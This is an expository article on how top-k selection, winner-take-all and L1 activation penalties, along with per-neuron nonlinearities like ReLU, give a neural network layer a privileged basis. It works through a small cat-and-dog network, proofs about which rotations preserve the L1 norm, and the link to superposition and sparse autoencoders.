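# Top-k, winner-take-all and L1 activation penalties: how sparsity selects a neuron basis

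## Neurons, rotations and what makes a basis special

An artificial neural network computes an output from an input in a series of layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers, and each number is computed as a weighted sum of the numbers in the previous layer, usually followed by a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A neuron is one coordinate of a hidden layer, and its activation is its value for a particular input. A hidden layer with a thousand neurons can be treated as a thousand-dimensional space, where each neuron is an axis and each input corresponds to a point.

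People who try to reverse-engineer trained networks would like to read them neuron by neuron, and in image classifiers this sometimes works. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to early neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curves and little else, but adds that neurons this selective seem rare in language models. For example, the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them.

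One possible remedy is to train the network so that few neurons are active at a time. Top-k selection keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. When k is one, this is called winner-take-all. An L1 penalty works more gently, by adding the sum of the absolute values of the activations to the training loss. Both methods act on individual neurons, so they depend on which axes count as neurons. Many networks have no such dependence.

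### A layer in which no axis is special

Suppose a linear network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. The first input is 1 if a picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, and the second is the same for dogs. The hidden layer is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h, where W₁ has rows (5, 0) and (0, 5) and W₂ is the row (2, 1). The first neuron is 5 if the picture contains a cat and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether it contains a dog. The second neuron responds to dogs in the same way, regardless of cats, so anyone inspecting the network would label the neurons "cat" and "dog".

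Suppose we now rotate the hidden layer, where a rotation is any change of axes that preserves lengths and angles, including reflections. Let R be the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). We replace W₁ with RW₁, which has rows (3, 4) and (−4, 3), and W₂ with W₂Rᵀ, which is (2, −1). The transpose Rᵀ undoes R, so W₂RᵀRW₁x = W₂W₁x for every input x, and the two networks compute the same function. The first three columns of numbers below show this, and the last two show what happens when we put a nonlinear function between the layers.

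| Input (cat, dog) | Original h | Rotated h | Output of both networks | Rotated h after ReLU | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (5, 0) | (3, −4) | 10 | (3, 0) | 6 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (4, 3) | 5 | (4, 3) | 5 |
| (1, 1) | (5, 5) | (7, −1) | 15 | (7, 0) | 14 |

In the rotated network both neurons respond to cats and to dogs. Nothing about the network's behaviour favours one version over the other, and nor does an ordinary penalty on large weights, since the squared weights add up to 55 in both. Asking what the first neuron means therefore has no answer in this network. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, make the same argument in general form. This is rotational symmetry: rotating a hidden layer, and undoing the rotation in the next one, changes neither the output nor the training objective. (The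 absolute activations do change, from a total of 5 to a total of 7 on the cat picture, which is where an L1 penalty gets its grip.)

Large language models contain something similar. Nearly all of them are transformers, in which every layer uses plain matrix multiplications to read from and add to a shared vector called the residual stream. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, trained transformers of about 200 million parameters. In one of them, they replaced the normalisation step, which depends slightly on the axes, with a version that does not, and then applied a random rotation to every matrix that touches the stream. The loss stayed close to its baseline of about 3.02 nats.

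In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates reached extreme values at some point in a test batch, although by the argument above none should stand out. Training had favoured particular axes that the finished network did not need. After ruling out the normalisation step and finding strong evidence against rounding error, Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each weight's update separately and so depends on the axes used to express the weights. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outlier coordinates in a model of only 12 million parameters and also attributed them to Adam. This matters for any claim about sparsity, because a network trained with Adam may favour its neuron axes for reasons unrelated to top-k or L1.

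### What ReLU already does

Most hidden layers are not linear. The classic nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero, separately for each neuron. In the original cat-and-dog network it changes nothing, because no activation is negative. In the rotated network it replaces the −4 and the −1 with zero, which makes two of the three outputs wrong. No other W₂ makes all three outputs correct, because the weight on the first neuron would have to be 10/3 for the cat picture and 15/7 for the picture with both animals.

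So ReLU breaks the rotational symmetry. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible changes of axes can be applied before an activation function and undone after it. For ReLU, these are exactly the reorderings of neurons combined with a positive rescaling of each one, so they always send neuron axes to neuron axes. A linear layer, by contrast, allows any invertible matrix, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in their survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. GELU and SiLU, which have largely replaced ReLU in language models, allow only reorderings, according to *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

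The rotational symmetry breaks because the function is applied to each neuron separately, not merely because it is nonlinear. Zhao and colleagues also list a nonlinear function that scales the whole activation vector according to its length and keeps the full rotational symmetry. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) concludes that individual neurons result from the designer's choice of functions and are not an intrinsic part of the vector space.

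A basis is privileged if the architecture or training objective treats its axes differently from rotated ones. The hidden layer of an ordinary ReLU network therefore has a privileged basis even without a sparsity term. The effect also appears in trained networks. Brown and colleagues took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, randomly rotated one layer just before its nonlinearity, froze it, retrained everything above, and then moved on to the next layer. Retraining could not undo the rotations, and accuracy fell about as much as when they left the same layers at random, untrained weights. Godfrey and colleagues changed only one layer at a time and found that the later layers recovered much better from a random reordering and rescaling than from a random rotation.

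Godfrey and colleagues also tested whether human visual concepts align with the neuron axes. They counted how many units of an image network matched such a concept, then counted again along rotated axes. Rotation lowered the count when there was a ReLU at the point of measurement, but not in two networks without one. This is decent evidence that a per-neuron nonlinearity makes at least some interpretable structure align more closely with the neurons.

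If every network put the same features on its neurons, two training runs from different random starts should give the same neurons in a different order. Brown and colleagues tested this by finding the reordering that best matched the neurons of two runs. Making the networks wider hardly improved the match, and for all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks matched each other less well than two untrained ones did. Different runs may learn different features, so the features within each network could still align with its neurons, but these results make it less likely that ReLU alone is enough to align them.

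The baseline for top-k or an L1 penalty is therefore a ReLU network of the same size trained with the same optimiser, since an improvement over a linear layer would prove very little.

### Features, superposition and sparsity

A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog" or "is written in French", that the network represents, usually as a direction in a hidden layer. If feature i has direction wᵢ and strength fᵢ on some input, the activation vector is f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … . Elhage and colleagues concede that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily, and nobody seems to have improved much on their working definitions. Experimenters choose the features in a toy model and can look up their directions, but they have to estimate them in a real network.

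A layer with m neurons can have at most m mutually orthogonal directions. Superposition is the representation of more than m features by directions that are not orthogonal. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, are stored in a single number h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) recovers the first and ReLU(−h) the second, except when both features are present and cancel, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01 this is one input in ten thousand, but at p = 0.5 it is one in four.

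The example needs sparse features, meaning features that are rarely present. This sparsity is a property of the data. It differs from activation sparsity, in which few neurons are nonzero on any one input. Even when features are rare, most neurons can be nonzero on most inputs if each feature is spread over many neurons. Weight sparsity, in which few weights are nonzero, is a third property.

Activation sparsity varies in degree. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, note that models with GELU or SiLU produce many values near zero but none exactly zero, so they measure how many activations they can delete before performance drops by more than 1%. Training for sparsity leaves far fewer neurons active. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), trained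 with an L1 penalty, has fewer than 30 nonzero neurons per layer on average. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used top-k selection to train a small language model on children's stories. In the main version, each layer keeps at most 8 of 8,192 activations.

There is a second way to bring sparsity to bear, and it leaves the network as it is. One trains an ordinary network, records its activations, and only then looks for a large set of directions such that each recorded vector is close to a sum of a few of them. The result is a fitted dictionary. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that, in the form Korznikov and colleagues describe, rebuilds an activation vector x as

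x̂ = W_dec · TopK(W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec.

The matrix W_enc computes a score for each dictionary entry, TopK keeps only the highest scores, and W_dec adds up the corresponding directions. TopK selects among dictionary entries, so the network's own neurons play no special part in it. Rotating all the recorded activations by R and replacing W_enc by W_encRᵀ, W_dec by RW_dec and b_dec by Rb_dec leaves the reconstruction error and the active entries unchanged. A dictionary can therefore succeed equally well whether the features lie along single neurons or at angles between them, and its success is not evidence that the neuron basis matters.

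### Three claims that people run together

The following three statements sound alike and often stand in for one another:

1. The layer has a privileged basis.
2. Its features are neuron-aligned, meaning that each feature's direction lies along, or close to, a single neuron's axis.
3. Its neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one feature. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic.

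The first can hold without the second. Suppose we add 10 to both neurons in the rotated cat-and-dog network before the ReLU acts. The hidden values for the three pictures become (13, 6), (14, 13) and (17, 9), and an empty picture gives (10, 10). These values are all positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. If we then subtract 10 from each neuron's output, the network is right on every picture again. The architecture still privileges the neuron axes because it applies a ReLU to each neuron, but the cat and dog directions lie well away from both axes.

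Real training can also produce this mismatch, and *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways. A network that has to multiply two numbers x and y can use the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and its neurons then respond to x + y and x − y when an observer was looking for x and y. Training may also stop at a good solution that isn't the best one. The essay gives a reason to expect this with sparse features in particular. Two features that share neurons interfere only when both are present, so if that is rare, the pressure to separate them is weak, and noise in training may swamp it. The push that ReLU supplies could then be real but too weak to decide where most features go.

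The second claim does not guarantee the third either. If a cat adds 5 to the first neuron and a dog adds 2 to it, while the second neuron stays at zero, both features are perfectly aligned with the same neuron axis. The first neuron is then polysemantic even though the second is unused. A random starting point can cause this kind of collision.

The converses also fail. The first network in this section had no privileged basis, but its features lay on the axes because the weights happened to be chosen that way. And if a two-neuron layer represents only one feature, with direction (3, 4), both neurons are monosemantic but the feature is aligned with neither. Superposition does make some neurons polysemantic, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two orthogonal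 features rotated 45 degrees from the axes. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features' directions still don't overlap, and rotating the axes to match them restores one feature per neuron.

A layer's design determines whether it has a privileged basis, but finding out whether features align with that basis requires an experiment. The natural test is a rotated control, which repeats the measurement meant to show that the neurons are special on randomly rotated axes. Elhage and colleagues did this with kurtosis, a measure of how much a few extremes dominate a set of values, which should be about 3 if the axes are arbitrary. In the residual stream, kurtosis was far above 3 on the original axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. For a network trained with top-k or an L1 penalty, the difference between the original and rotated measurements combines the effect of sparsity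 with those of the activation function and Adam. Isolating the effect of sparsity requires comparing the network with a second one trained in the same way but without the sparsity.

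## Why an L1 penalty on activations prefers some bases

An L1 penalty adds λ times the average of |h₁| + |h₂| + … + |h_m| to the training loss, where h₁ to h_m are the activations of a layer with m neurons and λ sets the penalty's strength.

1. The network can rotate its hidden layer at no cost to the task.
2. A rotation preserves the L2 norm of the activations, which is their ordinary length √(h₁² + … + h_m²), but it generally changes the L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values.
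3. The only rotations that preserve the L1 norm of every vector are signed permutations, which reorder the axes and flip their signs.
4. Training therefore settles on the rotation with the lowest average L1 norm, and this puts each feature on its own neuron.

The statements about norms are purely mathematical. Free rotation holds only for linear layers, and the conclusion also depends on assumptions about the data, the weights and the optimiser.

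### Which rotations preserve the L1 norm

Let P be a rotation that preserves the L1 norm of every vector, and apply it to the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The result is column i of P, with entries p₁ to p_m. Because P preserves length, the squares of these entries add up to 1. Because P also preserves the L1 norm, their absolute values add up to 1 too. But

(|p₁| + … + |p_m|)² = (p₁² + … + p_m²) + 2(|p₁||p₂| + |p₁||p₃| + …),

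so the cross terms must add up to zero. Only one entry of the column can then be nonzero, and it must be 1 or −1. The columns of a rotation are mutually orthogonal, so two columns cannot have their nonzero entries in the same row, and P is a signed permutation.

The blog post *Isometries of the Vector p-Norms* gives the more general result that no other square matrix preserves the L1 norm, and that the same holds for every p-norm (the pth root of the sum of |hᵢ|ᵖ) except p = 2. So a penalty on fourth powers would privilege the neuron axes just as much, but it would push features away from them. A unit-length feature on an axis has a fourth-power sum of 1, while one halfway between two axes has a sum of 0.5. *Complete Dictionary Learning via ℓ⁴-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group* (Zhai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) instead maximises fourth powers to find sparse axes.

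The penalty can't determine which neuron represents which feature, or with which sign. Ten neurons have 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, arrangements with the same penalty, so two training runs could at best agree up to a signed permutation.

### One active feature

If two neurons represent one active feature of unit length, at an angle t from the first neuron's axis, their activations are (cos t, sin t). The L2 norm is 1 at every angle, but between 0° and 90° the L1 norm is cos t + sin t. The L1 norm rises from 1 at the first axis to 1.366 at 30° and 1.414 at 45°, then falls back to 1 at the second axis.

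The penalty rises most steeply at the axis, where one degree of rotation adds about 1.7%, because the absolute value has a kink at zero. A smooth penalty that treats positive and negative values alike is flat at zero, so a small activation on the second neuron adds almost nothing to it. In *Beyond Vintage Rotation*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that smooth criteria of this kind can miss the true sparse axes even with unlimited data.

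The more neurons a layer has, the more a change of basis can reduce its L1 penalty. *Approximating Orthogonal Matrices with Effective Givens Factorization* (Frerix and Bruna, 2019) studies the sum of the absolute entries of a d-by-d rotation matrix, divided by d. This equals the average L1 penalty in a layer with d orthogonal unit-length features, if exactly one is active at a time and all are equally common. The minimum is 1, which only signed permutations reach. The maximum is √d, which requires a Hadamard matrix, a rotation whose entries all have the same absolute value. With 1,024 neurons, spreading every feature evenly over the layer would make the penalty 32 times as large as giving each feature its own neuron.

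### How the saving depends on the data

Real inputs usually activate many features at once, which makes the saving smaller. Suppose the features f₁, f₂, … are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. A neuron on rotated axes has activation q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + …, where the squares of the coefficients sum to 1. The activation therefore has variance 1 for every rotation, but its expected absolute value depends on how many features the neuron mixes. If the neuron mixes many features in similar proportions, its activation is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and the expected absolute value approaches √(2/π) ≈ 0.798.

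| Distribution of each feature | Expected absolute value on its own axis | Cost of thorough mixing relative to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1, equally likely | 1 | 0.80 |
| Uniform | 0.866 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian | 0.798 | 1 |
| Laplace | 0.707 | 1.13 |
| Gaussian, active 5% of the time | 0.178 | 4.5 |
| Gaussian, active 1% of the time | 0.080 | 10 |

The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian, and its expected absolute value at unit variance is 1/√2. The last two rows use the model of a sparse feature that Zhai and colleagues adopt, a Gaussian value multiplied by a switch that is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise. For the product to have variance 1, the Gaussian needs a standard deviation of 1/√θ, which gives an expected absolute value of θ × 0.798/√θ = 0.798√θ. Aligning the basis with the features therefore reduces the L1 penalty by a factor of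 up to 1/√θ.

For these on-off features, alignment minimizes the expected L1 penalty. On a given input, let S be the sum of qᵢ² over the active features. Given which features are active, the neuron's activation is Gaussian with variance S/θ, so its expected absolute value is 0.798√(S/θ). S lies between 0 and 1, so √S is at least S, and S averages θ. The average penalty over all inputs is therefore at least 0.798√θ, with equality only if S is always 0 or 1, which requires the neuron to read a single feature. Partial mixing gives intermediate values. At 5% activity, the average penalty is 0.249 for an equal mixture of 2 features, 0.342 for 4, 0.622 for 20, and 0.776 for 100.

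The Gaussian row is the case in which the argument gives nothing. If the features are Gaussian and have equal variances, every rotation has the same expected L1 norm. The penalty still privileges the neuron axes, but on this data it has no effect on which rotation training chooses. (Independent component analysis meets the same obstacle when it tries to recover independent sources from their mixtures.)

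The L1 penalty does prefer one basis when Gaussian features have unequal variances. With standard deviations of 3 and 1, the expected penalty is 0.798 × (3 + 1) = 3.19 when each feature is aligned with a neuron. After a 45° rotation, both neurons have variance 5 and the expected penalty rises to 0.798 × 2√5 = 3.57. The penalty is lowest when the neurons align with the principal components, the axes of greatest and least variance, although none of the activations are sparse. The features of a network with an L1 penalty could therefore line up with its neurons for a reason that has little to do with sparsity.

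For the first two rows of the table, the L1 penalty is higher when neurons align with the features. If two independent features are always +1 or −1 and each has its own neuron, each neuron adds 1 to the penalty. On axes halfway between the features, the neurons respond to their sum and difference instead. Each neuron is then zero half the time and ±1.414 otherwise, so it adds only 0.707 on average.

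Features that are often present together can have the same effect. Suppose a cat and a dog each have strength 1 when present. On aligned axes, the L1 penalty is 1 for a picture with one animal and 2 for a picture with both. On diagonal axes, it is 1.414 in either case. The average penalty is lower on the diagonal axes when more than about 41% of the non-empty pictures contain both animals. If cats and dogs appear independently, this happens when each is in more than 59% of all pictures.

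Statisticians have long faced a similar problem in factor analysis, which explains many observed variables, such as answers to a personality questionnaire, by a few hidden factors. A matrix of loadings records how strongly each factor affects each variable. *Sparse estimation via nonconcave penalized likelihood in a factor analysis model* (2012) explains that rotating the factors leaves the model's fit unchanged, so the analyst needs another criterion to choose the axes. The paper adds that minimizing the sum of the absolute loadings tends to give sparse solutions. Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, report that a family of related criteria tends to outperform traditional rotations when the true loadings are sparse.

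Cui and colleagues define a sparse loading matrix roughly as one in which more rows lie along each true axis than along any other direction. Even for some of these matrices, the true axes are not a strict local minimum of the L1 criterion, so a search that starts at the true axes can move away from them. They propose a penalty that keeps the kink at zero but stops growing for large entries. These results concern loadings, but a table of activations with one row per input has the same mathematical form, so the axes with the lowest L1 penalty may not be those of the features.

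### Whether training finds the cheapest rotation

When a layer can rotate freely, rotating it doesn't change the task loss, so the L1 penalty determines which rotation has the lowest total loss, even if λ is very small. But the gradient towards that rotation is proportional to λ. With a weak penalty, training may end before the layer has rotated far, or Adam's dependence on the axes may affect the basis more than the penalty does.

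Finding the rotation that minimises the L1 norm is also hard in general. Zhai and colleagues note that the problem is non-convex and NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. Frerix and Bruna study rotations of just two coordinates over a finite set of vectors. Between the angles at which some coordinate crosses zero, the second derivative of the total L1 norm is minus the norm itself, so the curve bends downwards and cannot have a minimum there. Every local minimum must therefore put at least one coordinate of one vector at exactly zero, which is a very weak guarantee of sparsity in a layer with thousands of inputs. Frerix and Bruna also conjecture that the sum of absolute entries of a rotation matrix has local minima that are not global. If so, gradient descent can stop at a suboptimal rotation even in their idealised problem.

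For some kinds of data, minimising an L1 norm provably finds the true feature axes. *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries* (2018) studies features that lie along unknown orthogonal axes and are each either zero or drawn from a Gaussian. It minimises the L1 norm of the data's projection onto one unit-length direction. From a suitable starting point, and with enough samples, the search converges with high probability to one of the true axes, up to sign. The number of samples the guarantee requires grows roughly as the fourth power of the dimension.

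The theorem covers a search for one direction at a time, but a network trains all its neurons together, and nothing keeps its features orthogonal. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* describes how two features can end up on the same neuron even when the layer has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

### The rescaling loophole

A network can also lower an L1 penalty by making all its activations smaller. In the cat-and-dog network, dividing W₁ by 100 and multiplying W₂ by 100 shrinks the activations for a cat picture from (5, 0) to (0.05, 0). W₂ grows from (2, 1) to (200, 100), so the output is still 10. The same rescaling lowers the L1 norm in the rotated version from 7 to 0.07. This is still 1.4 times the aligned value, but the difference between the two versions, which pushes training towards alignment, has shrunk from 2 to 0.02.

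If A is the average L1 norm before rescaling, dividing the activations by c reduces the penalty to λA/c. Increasing c makes this arbitrarily small, so the penalised loss pushes the activations towards zero without ever reaching a minimum. The rescaling also works exactly with ReLU, because multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, but not with GELU or SiLU.

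Weight decay, which adds μ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, closes the loophole. Let B be the sum of the squared entries of W₂ before rescaling. If we count only the decay on W₂, the cost is

λA/c + μBc².

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c³ = λA/(2μB), and substituting this back gives a combined penalty of about 1.89 (λA)^(2/3) (μB)^(1/3). Rotation does not change B, so the rotation with the smallest A still has the lowest penalty, but its advantage is smaller. For features active 5% of the time, the 4.5-fold reduction in A becomes a 2.7-fold reduction in the combined penalty. The combined penalty also vanishes as μ goes to zero. Decay on W₁ slightly favors this rescaling, since shrinking the activations means shrinking W₁, but it doesn't change the order of the rotations.

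Another solution is to tie the two sets of weights. In an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input, the designer can require W₂ to be the transpose of W₁. Dividing W₁ by c then also divides W₂ by c, so the output shrinks by c² and the task loss rises.

The designer can also fix lengths directly. *Sparse Principal Component Analysis via Rotation and Truncation* (2014) uses an L1 penalty and requires every sparse direction to have length one, and Zhai and colleagues allow only orthogonal matrices. In a network, normalisation has to set the size of the activations before the penalty is applied. If it comes after the penalised activations and rescales them to a standard length, it undoes any shrinkage, so W₂ does not need to grow and weight decay on it no longer helps.

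Researchers who add an L1 penalty therefore need to report how they control the scale of the activations. Shrinking every activation lowers both the average L1 norm and the number of activations above a fixed threshold, so neither drop is evidence of sparsity by itself.

### The penalty after a ReLU

Most of the hidden layers that people penalise contain a ReLU or something similar, so they cannot rotate freely. The ReLU also makes every activation non-negative, so the L1 norm is the sum h₁ + … + h_m, and its average over the data is the sum of the neurons' mean activations. A neuron that is at 1 on every input therefore incurs the same average penalty as one that is at 20 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest. Sparse activity lowers the penalty only if something else holds the scale fixed, as the assumption of unit variance did in the table above.

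A plain sum also allows some mixing of features without increasing the L1 penalty. A reader commented below the post on isometries that stochastic matrices, whose entries are non-negative and whose columns each add up to 1, preserve the L1 norm of non-negative vectors. For example, applying the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) to the hidden layer of the original cat-and-dog network gives (4.5, 0.5) for the cat picture and (0.5, 4.5) for the dog picture, so both neurons respond to both animals. The ReLU doesn't change these values, the L1 norm of each vector is still 5, and changing W₂ to (2.125, 0.875) makes every output correct. Weight decay doesn't restore alignment in this example either, since the sum of all squared weights falls from 55 to about 46.

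This change of axes shortens the activation vectors and brings the two features closer together, so it is not a rotation. Requiring the features to stay orthogonal and keep their lengths would rule it out, but the task and an L1 penalty alone do not require this.

The penalty acts strongly against larger departures from the axes. With a ReLU, the rotated cat-and-dog network needs an offset, and the smallest sufficient one adds 4 to the second neuron. The hidden values are then (3, 0) for a cat, (4, 7) for a dog and (0, 4) for an empty picture. Suppose 90% of pictures are empty, 5% contain only a cat and 5% only a dog. The average L1 norm is 4.3 in the rotated network and 0.5 in the aligned one, mainly because the offset gives every empty picture a norm of 4. So when features are rare, the penalty can still favour alignment after a ReLU, though partly because activations must be non-negative.

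### L1 on activations and L1 on weights

People also often apply L1 penalties to a network's weights, which is easy to confuse with penalising its activations. In *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, Ng (2004) analyses the penalty on weights for logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum of the inputs. He calls a learning algorithm rotationally invariant if rotating all the inputs, in both training and testing, leaves its predictions unchanged. Logistic regression is rotationally invariant with an L2 penalty on the weights but not with an L1 penalty. Under the L2 penalty, the weights can rotate with the inputs without changing their sum of squares.

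Ng shows that this matters when only a few inputs are relevant. With the L1 penalty, the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. For any rotationally invariant algorithm, there are problems where the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of inputs. In an experiment with 100 training examples, one relevant input and up to 1,000 inputs in total, the error rate stayed low with the L1 penalty. With the L2 penalty, it approached 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

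Ng lists neural networks trained by backpropagation as rotationally invariant, provided that their initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction. Adding an L1 penalty on hidden activations preserves this invariance. If a rotation M turns every input x into Mx, replacing W₁ with W₁Mᵀ leaves the hidden activations, and therefore the penalty, unchanged. The same replacement would generally change an L1 penalty on W₁, which depends on the choice of both input and hidden axes. The penalty on activations depends only on the choice of hidden axes, so Ng's result about needing fewer examples does not carry over to networks that penalise only their activations.

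An L1 penalty on weights can still privilege the hidden neurons. In the linear cat-and-dog network, the absolute weights add up to 13 in the original version and 17 in the rotated one. But this penalty favours neurons with few connections, which are not necessarily rarely active. A neuron connected to a single pixel has only one nonzero weight and may be active on almost every photograph. Comparing the whole image with a cat template takes thousands of nonzero weights, yet a neuron that does this may be inactive on nearly all photographs.

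## Why top-k and winner-take-all selection prefer some bases

An L1 penalty discourages activity, but how much remains depends on training. Top-k selection fixes the number of active neurons in advance. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, define it with a threshold τ, which is the kth largest activation in the layer and so changes from one input to the next. The layer passes on every activation of at least τ and replaces the others with zero.

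This version ranks neurons by value, so a strongly negative activation comes last. Selection by magnitude ranks them by |hᵢ|. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) use selection by magnitude, under the name AbsTopK, at many points inside small language models, generally keeping a quarter of the values at each. They found that some activation sparsity helped on top of weight sparsity, but too much worsened the trade-off between capability and interpretability.

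Winner-take-all is top-k selection with k = 1. Its local form divides the layer into blocks and keeps only the largest activation in each. In *Compete to Compute* (2013), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues trained networks with blocks of two neurons and no other nonlinearity in the competing layers. Exactly one neuron per block passes on its activation, even if both activations are negative, whereas two ReLU neurons can both be active or both be zero. Their later paper, *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014), nevertheless groups ReLU with local winner-take-all as a form of competition within small groups. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) treats a cruder version as the conventional one, in which the winner outputs 1 and the others output 0.

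For the activations (3, 2, −5, 1), the variants give:

| Rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Top-2 by value | (3, 2, 0, 0) |
| Top-2 by magnitude | (3, 0, −5, 0) |
| Winner-take-all by value | (3, 0, 0, 0) |
| Winner-take-all by value in two blocks of two | (3, 0, 0, 1) |
| The same blocks with binary output | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

Top-k and winner-take-all selection need a rule for breaking ties. *Local Competition and Uncertainty for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2020) mentions breaking them by index or at random. Ties affect the argument below only on the rare inputs where two activations are exactly equal.

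### Which rotations commute with selection

If T is the selection step, the network computes W₂T(W₁x). Rotating the hidden layer by R before selection and undoing the rotation after it gives W₂RᵀT(RW₁x). The two expressions agree for every hidden vector h and every W₂ only if R commutes with T, meaning that T(Rh) = RT(h). Every rotation commutes with T when k equals the layer width m, because T then does nothing, but very few do when k is smaller.

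When T selects entries by magnitude, it leaves a vector unchanged if and only if the vector has at most k nonzero entries. If h is such a vector and R commutes with T, then T(Rh) = RT(h) = Rh, so Rh also has at most k nonzero entries.

If k = 1, the unchanged vectors are those along a single axis, so R sends axes to axes. For larger k, they fill the subspaces spanned by k axes (planes, if k = 2). There are finitely many of these subspaces, and R is linear and invertible, so R must map each subspace onto one in the same set. The subspaces that contain axis i have only that axis in common, since k is less than m and we can therefore choose k axes that include i and omit any other given axis j. R sends axis i to a line that is the intersection of several such subspaces, and any such line is an axis.

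The rotation R preserves length, so it sends each unit axis vector to a unit axis vector or the negative of one. R is therefore a signed permutation. Conversely, reordering neurons or flipping signs doesn't change which activations have the largest magnitude, so every signed permutation commutes with T.

Selection by value always drops the smallest activation, so it changes any vector with a negative entry. The vectors it leaves unchanged have at most k nonzero entries, all positive. These vectors span the same subspaces as before, so R still maps axes to axes, but it can't map a positive axis vector to a negative one. R must therefore be a permutation with no sign flips.

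Winner-take-all within blocks has fewer symmetries. Each one still maps neuron axes to neuron axes with positive signs, but it must also keep neurons from the same block together, since otherwise two could survive where only one did before. The remaining symmetries reorder neurons within blocks, exchange whole blocks, or do both. For ten neurons, magnitude selection has the same 3.7 billion symmetries as an L1 penalty, value selection has 10! = 3,628,800, and winner-take-all with five blocks of two has 2⁵ × 5! = 3,840. Features that often occur on the same input are better represented in different blocks, because within a block only the stronger one survives.

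The binary version privileges the axes less sharply, because its output can stay the same under a rotation that is not a signed permutation. With three neurons, one example is subtracting twice the mean activation from each neuron, which turns (3, 0, 0) into (1, −2, −2). This is a reflection, which counts as a rotation here. It never changes which neuron is largest, so the binary output stays the same.

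Selection also permits fewer rescalings than ReLU. ReLU commutes with a separate positive rescaling of each neuron, but under top-k this can change which neurons are selected. Selection commutes only with rescaling the whole layer by one positive factor or, in the local version, each block by its own positive factor.

### How much activation a rotation loses

The proof establishes a privileged basis for any k below m, but the pressure to use it can be negligible. Suppose a layer has m = 1,000 independent standard Gaussian activations and selection removes only the one with the smallest magnitude. The expected square of that activation is about π/m², so the layer loses about π/m³ of its total squared activation, or three parts in a billion.

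The sum of squares is a convenient measure because rotation does not change it before selection. If features are aligned with neurons and at most k are active, magnitude selection removes nothing. The same holds for value selection if the active features have positive strengths. If every neuron instead mixes many features in similar proportions, its activation is nearly Gaussian, as in the previous section. Let magnitude selection keep a fraction p of a wide layer, and let τ be the cutoff that a standard Gaussian exceeds in magnitude with probability p. With φ for the Gaussian density, the surviving share of the squared activation is

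p + 2τφ(τ).

For p = 0.05, τ is 1.96 and φ(τ) is 0.0584, so the share is 0.05 + 0.23 = 0.28. Under value selection the share is p + τφ(τ), where τ is the cutoff that the activation, rather than its magnitude, exceeds with probability p.

| Neurons kept | Squared activation kept, by magnitude | Squared activation kept, by value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 50% |
| 25% | 72% | 46% |
| 10% | 44% | 32% |
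| 5% | 28% | 22% |
| 1% | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |

Keeping a quarter of the values by magnitude, as the weight-sparse models do, discourages mixing only moderately. The main model of Korznikov and colleagues keeps 8 of 8,192 activations, about 0.1%, so a thoroughly mixed code would lose nearly all of its squared activation. Winner-take-all in blocks of two discourages mixing only weakly. The larger and smaller of two independent standard Gaussians have the same mean square, so selecting by value keeps half of the squared activation on average, as a plain ReLU does.

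Magnitude selection can do worse than it does on Gaussian activations. If one active feature is spread evenly over the whole layer, every neuron has the same magnitude, and selection keeps exactly the fraction p.

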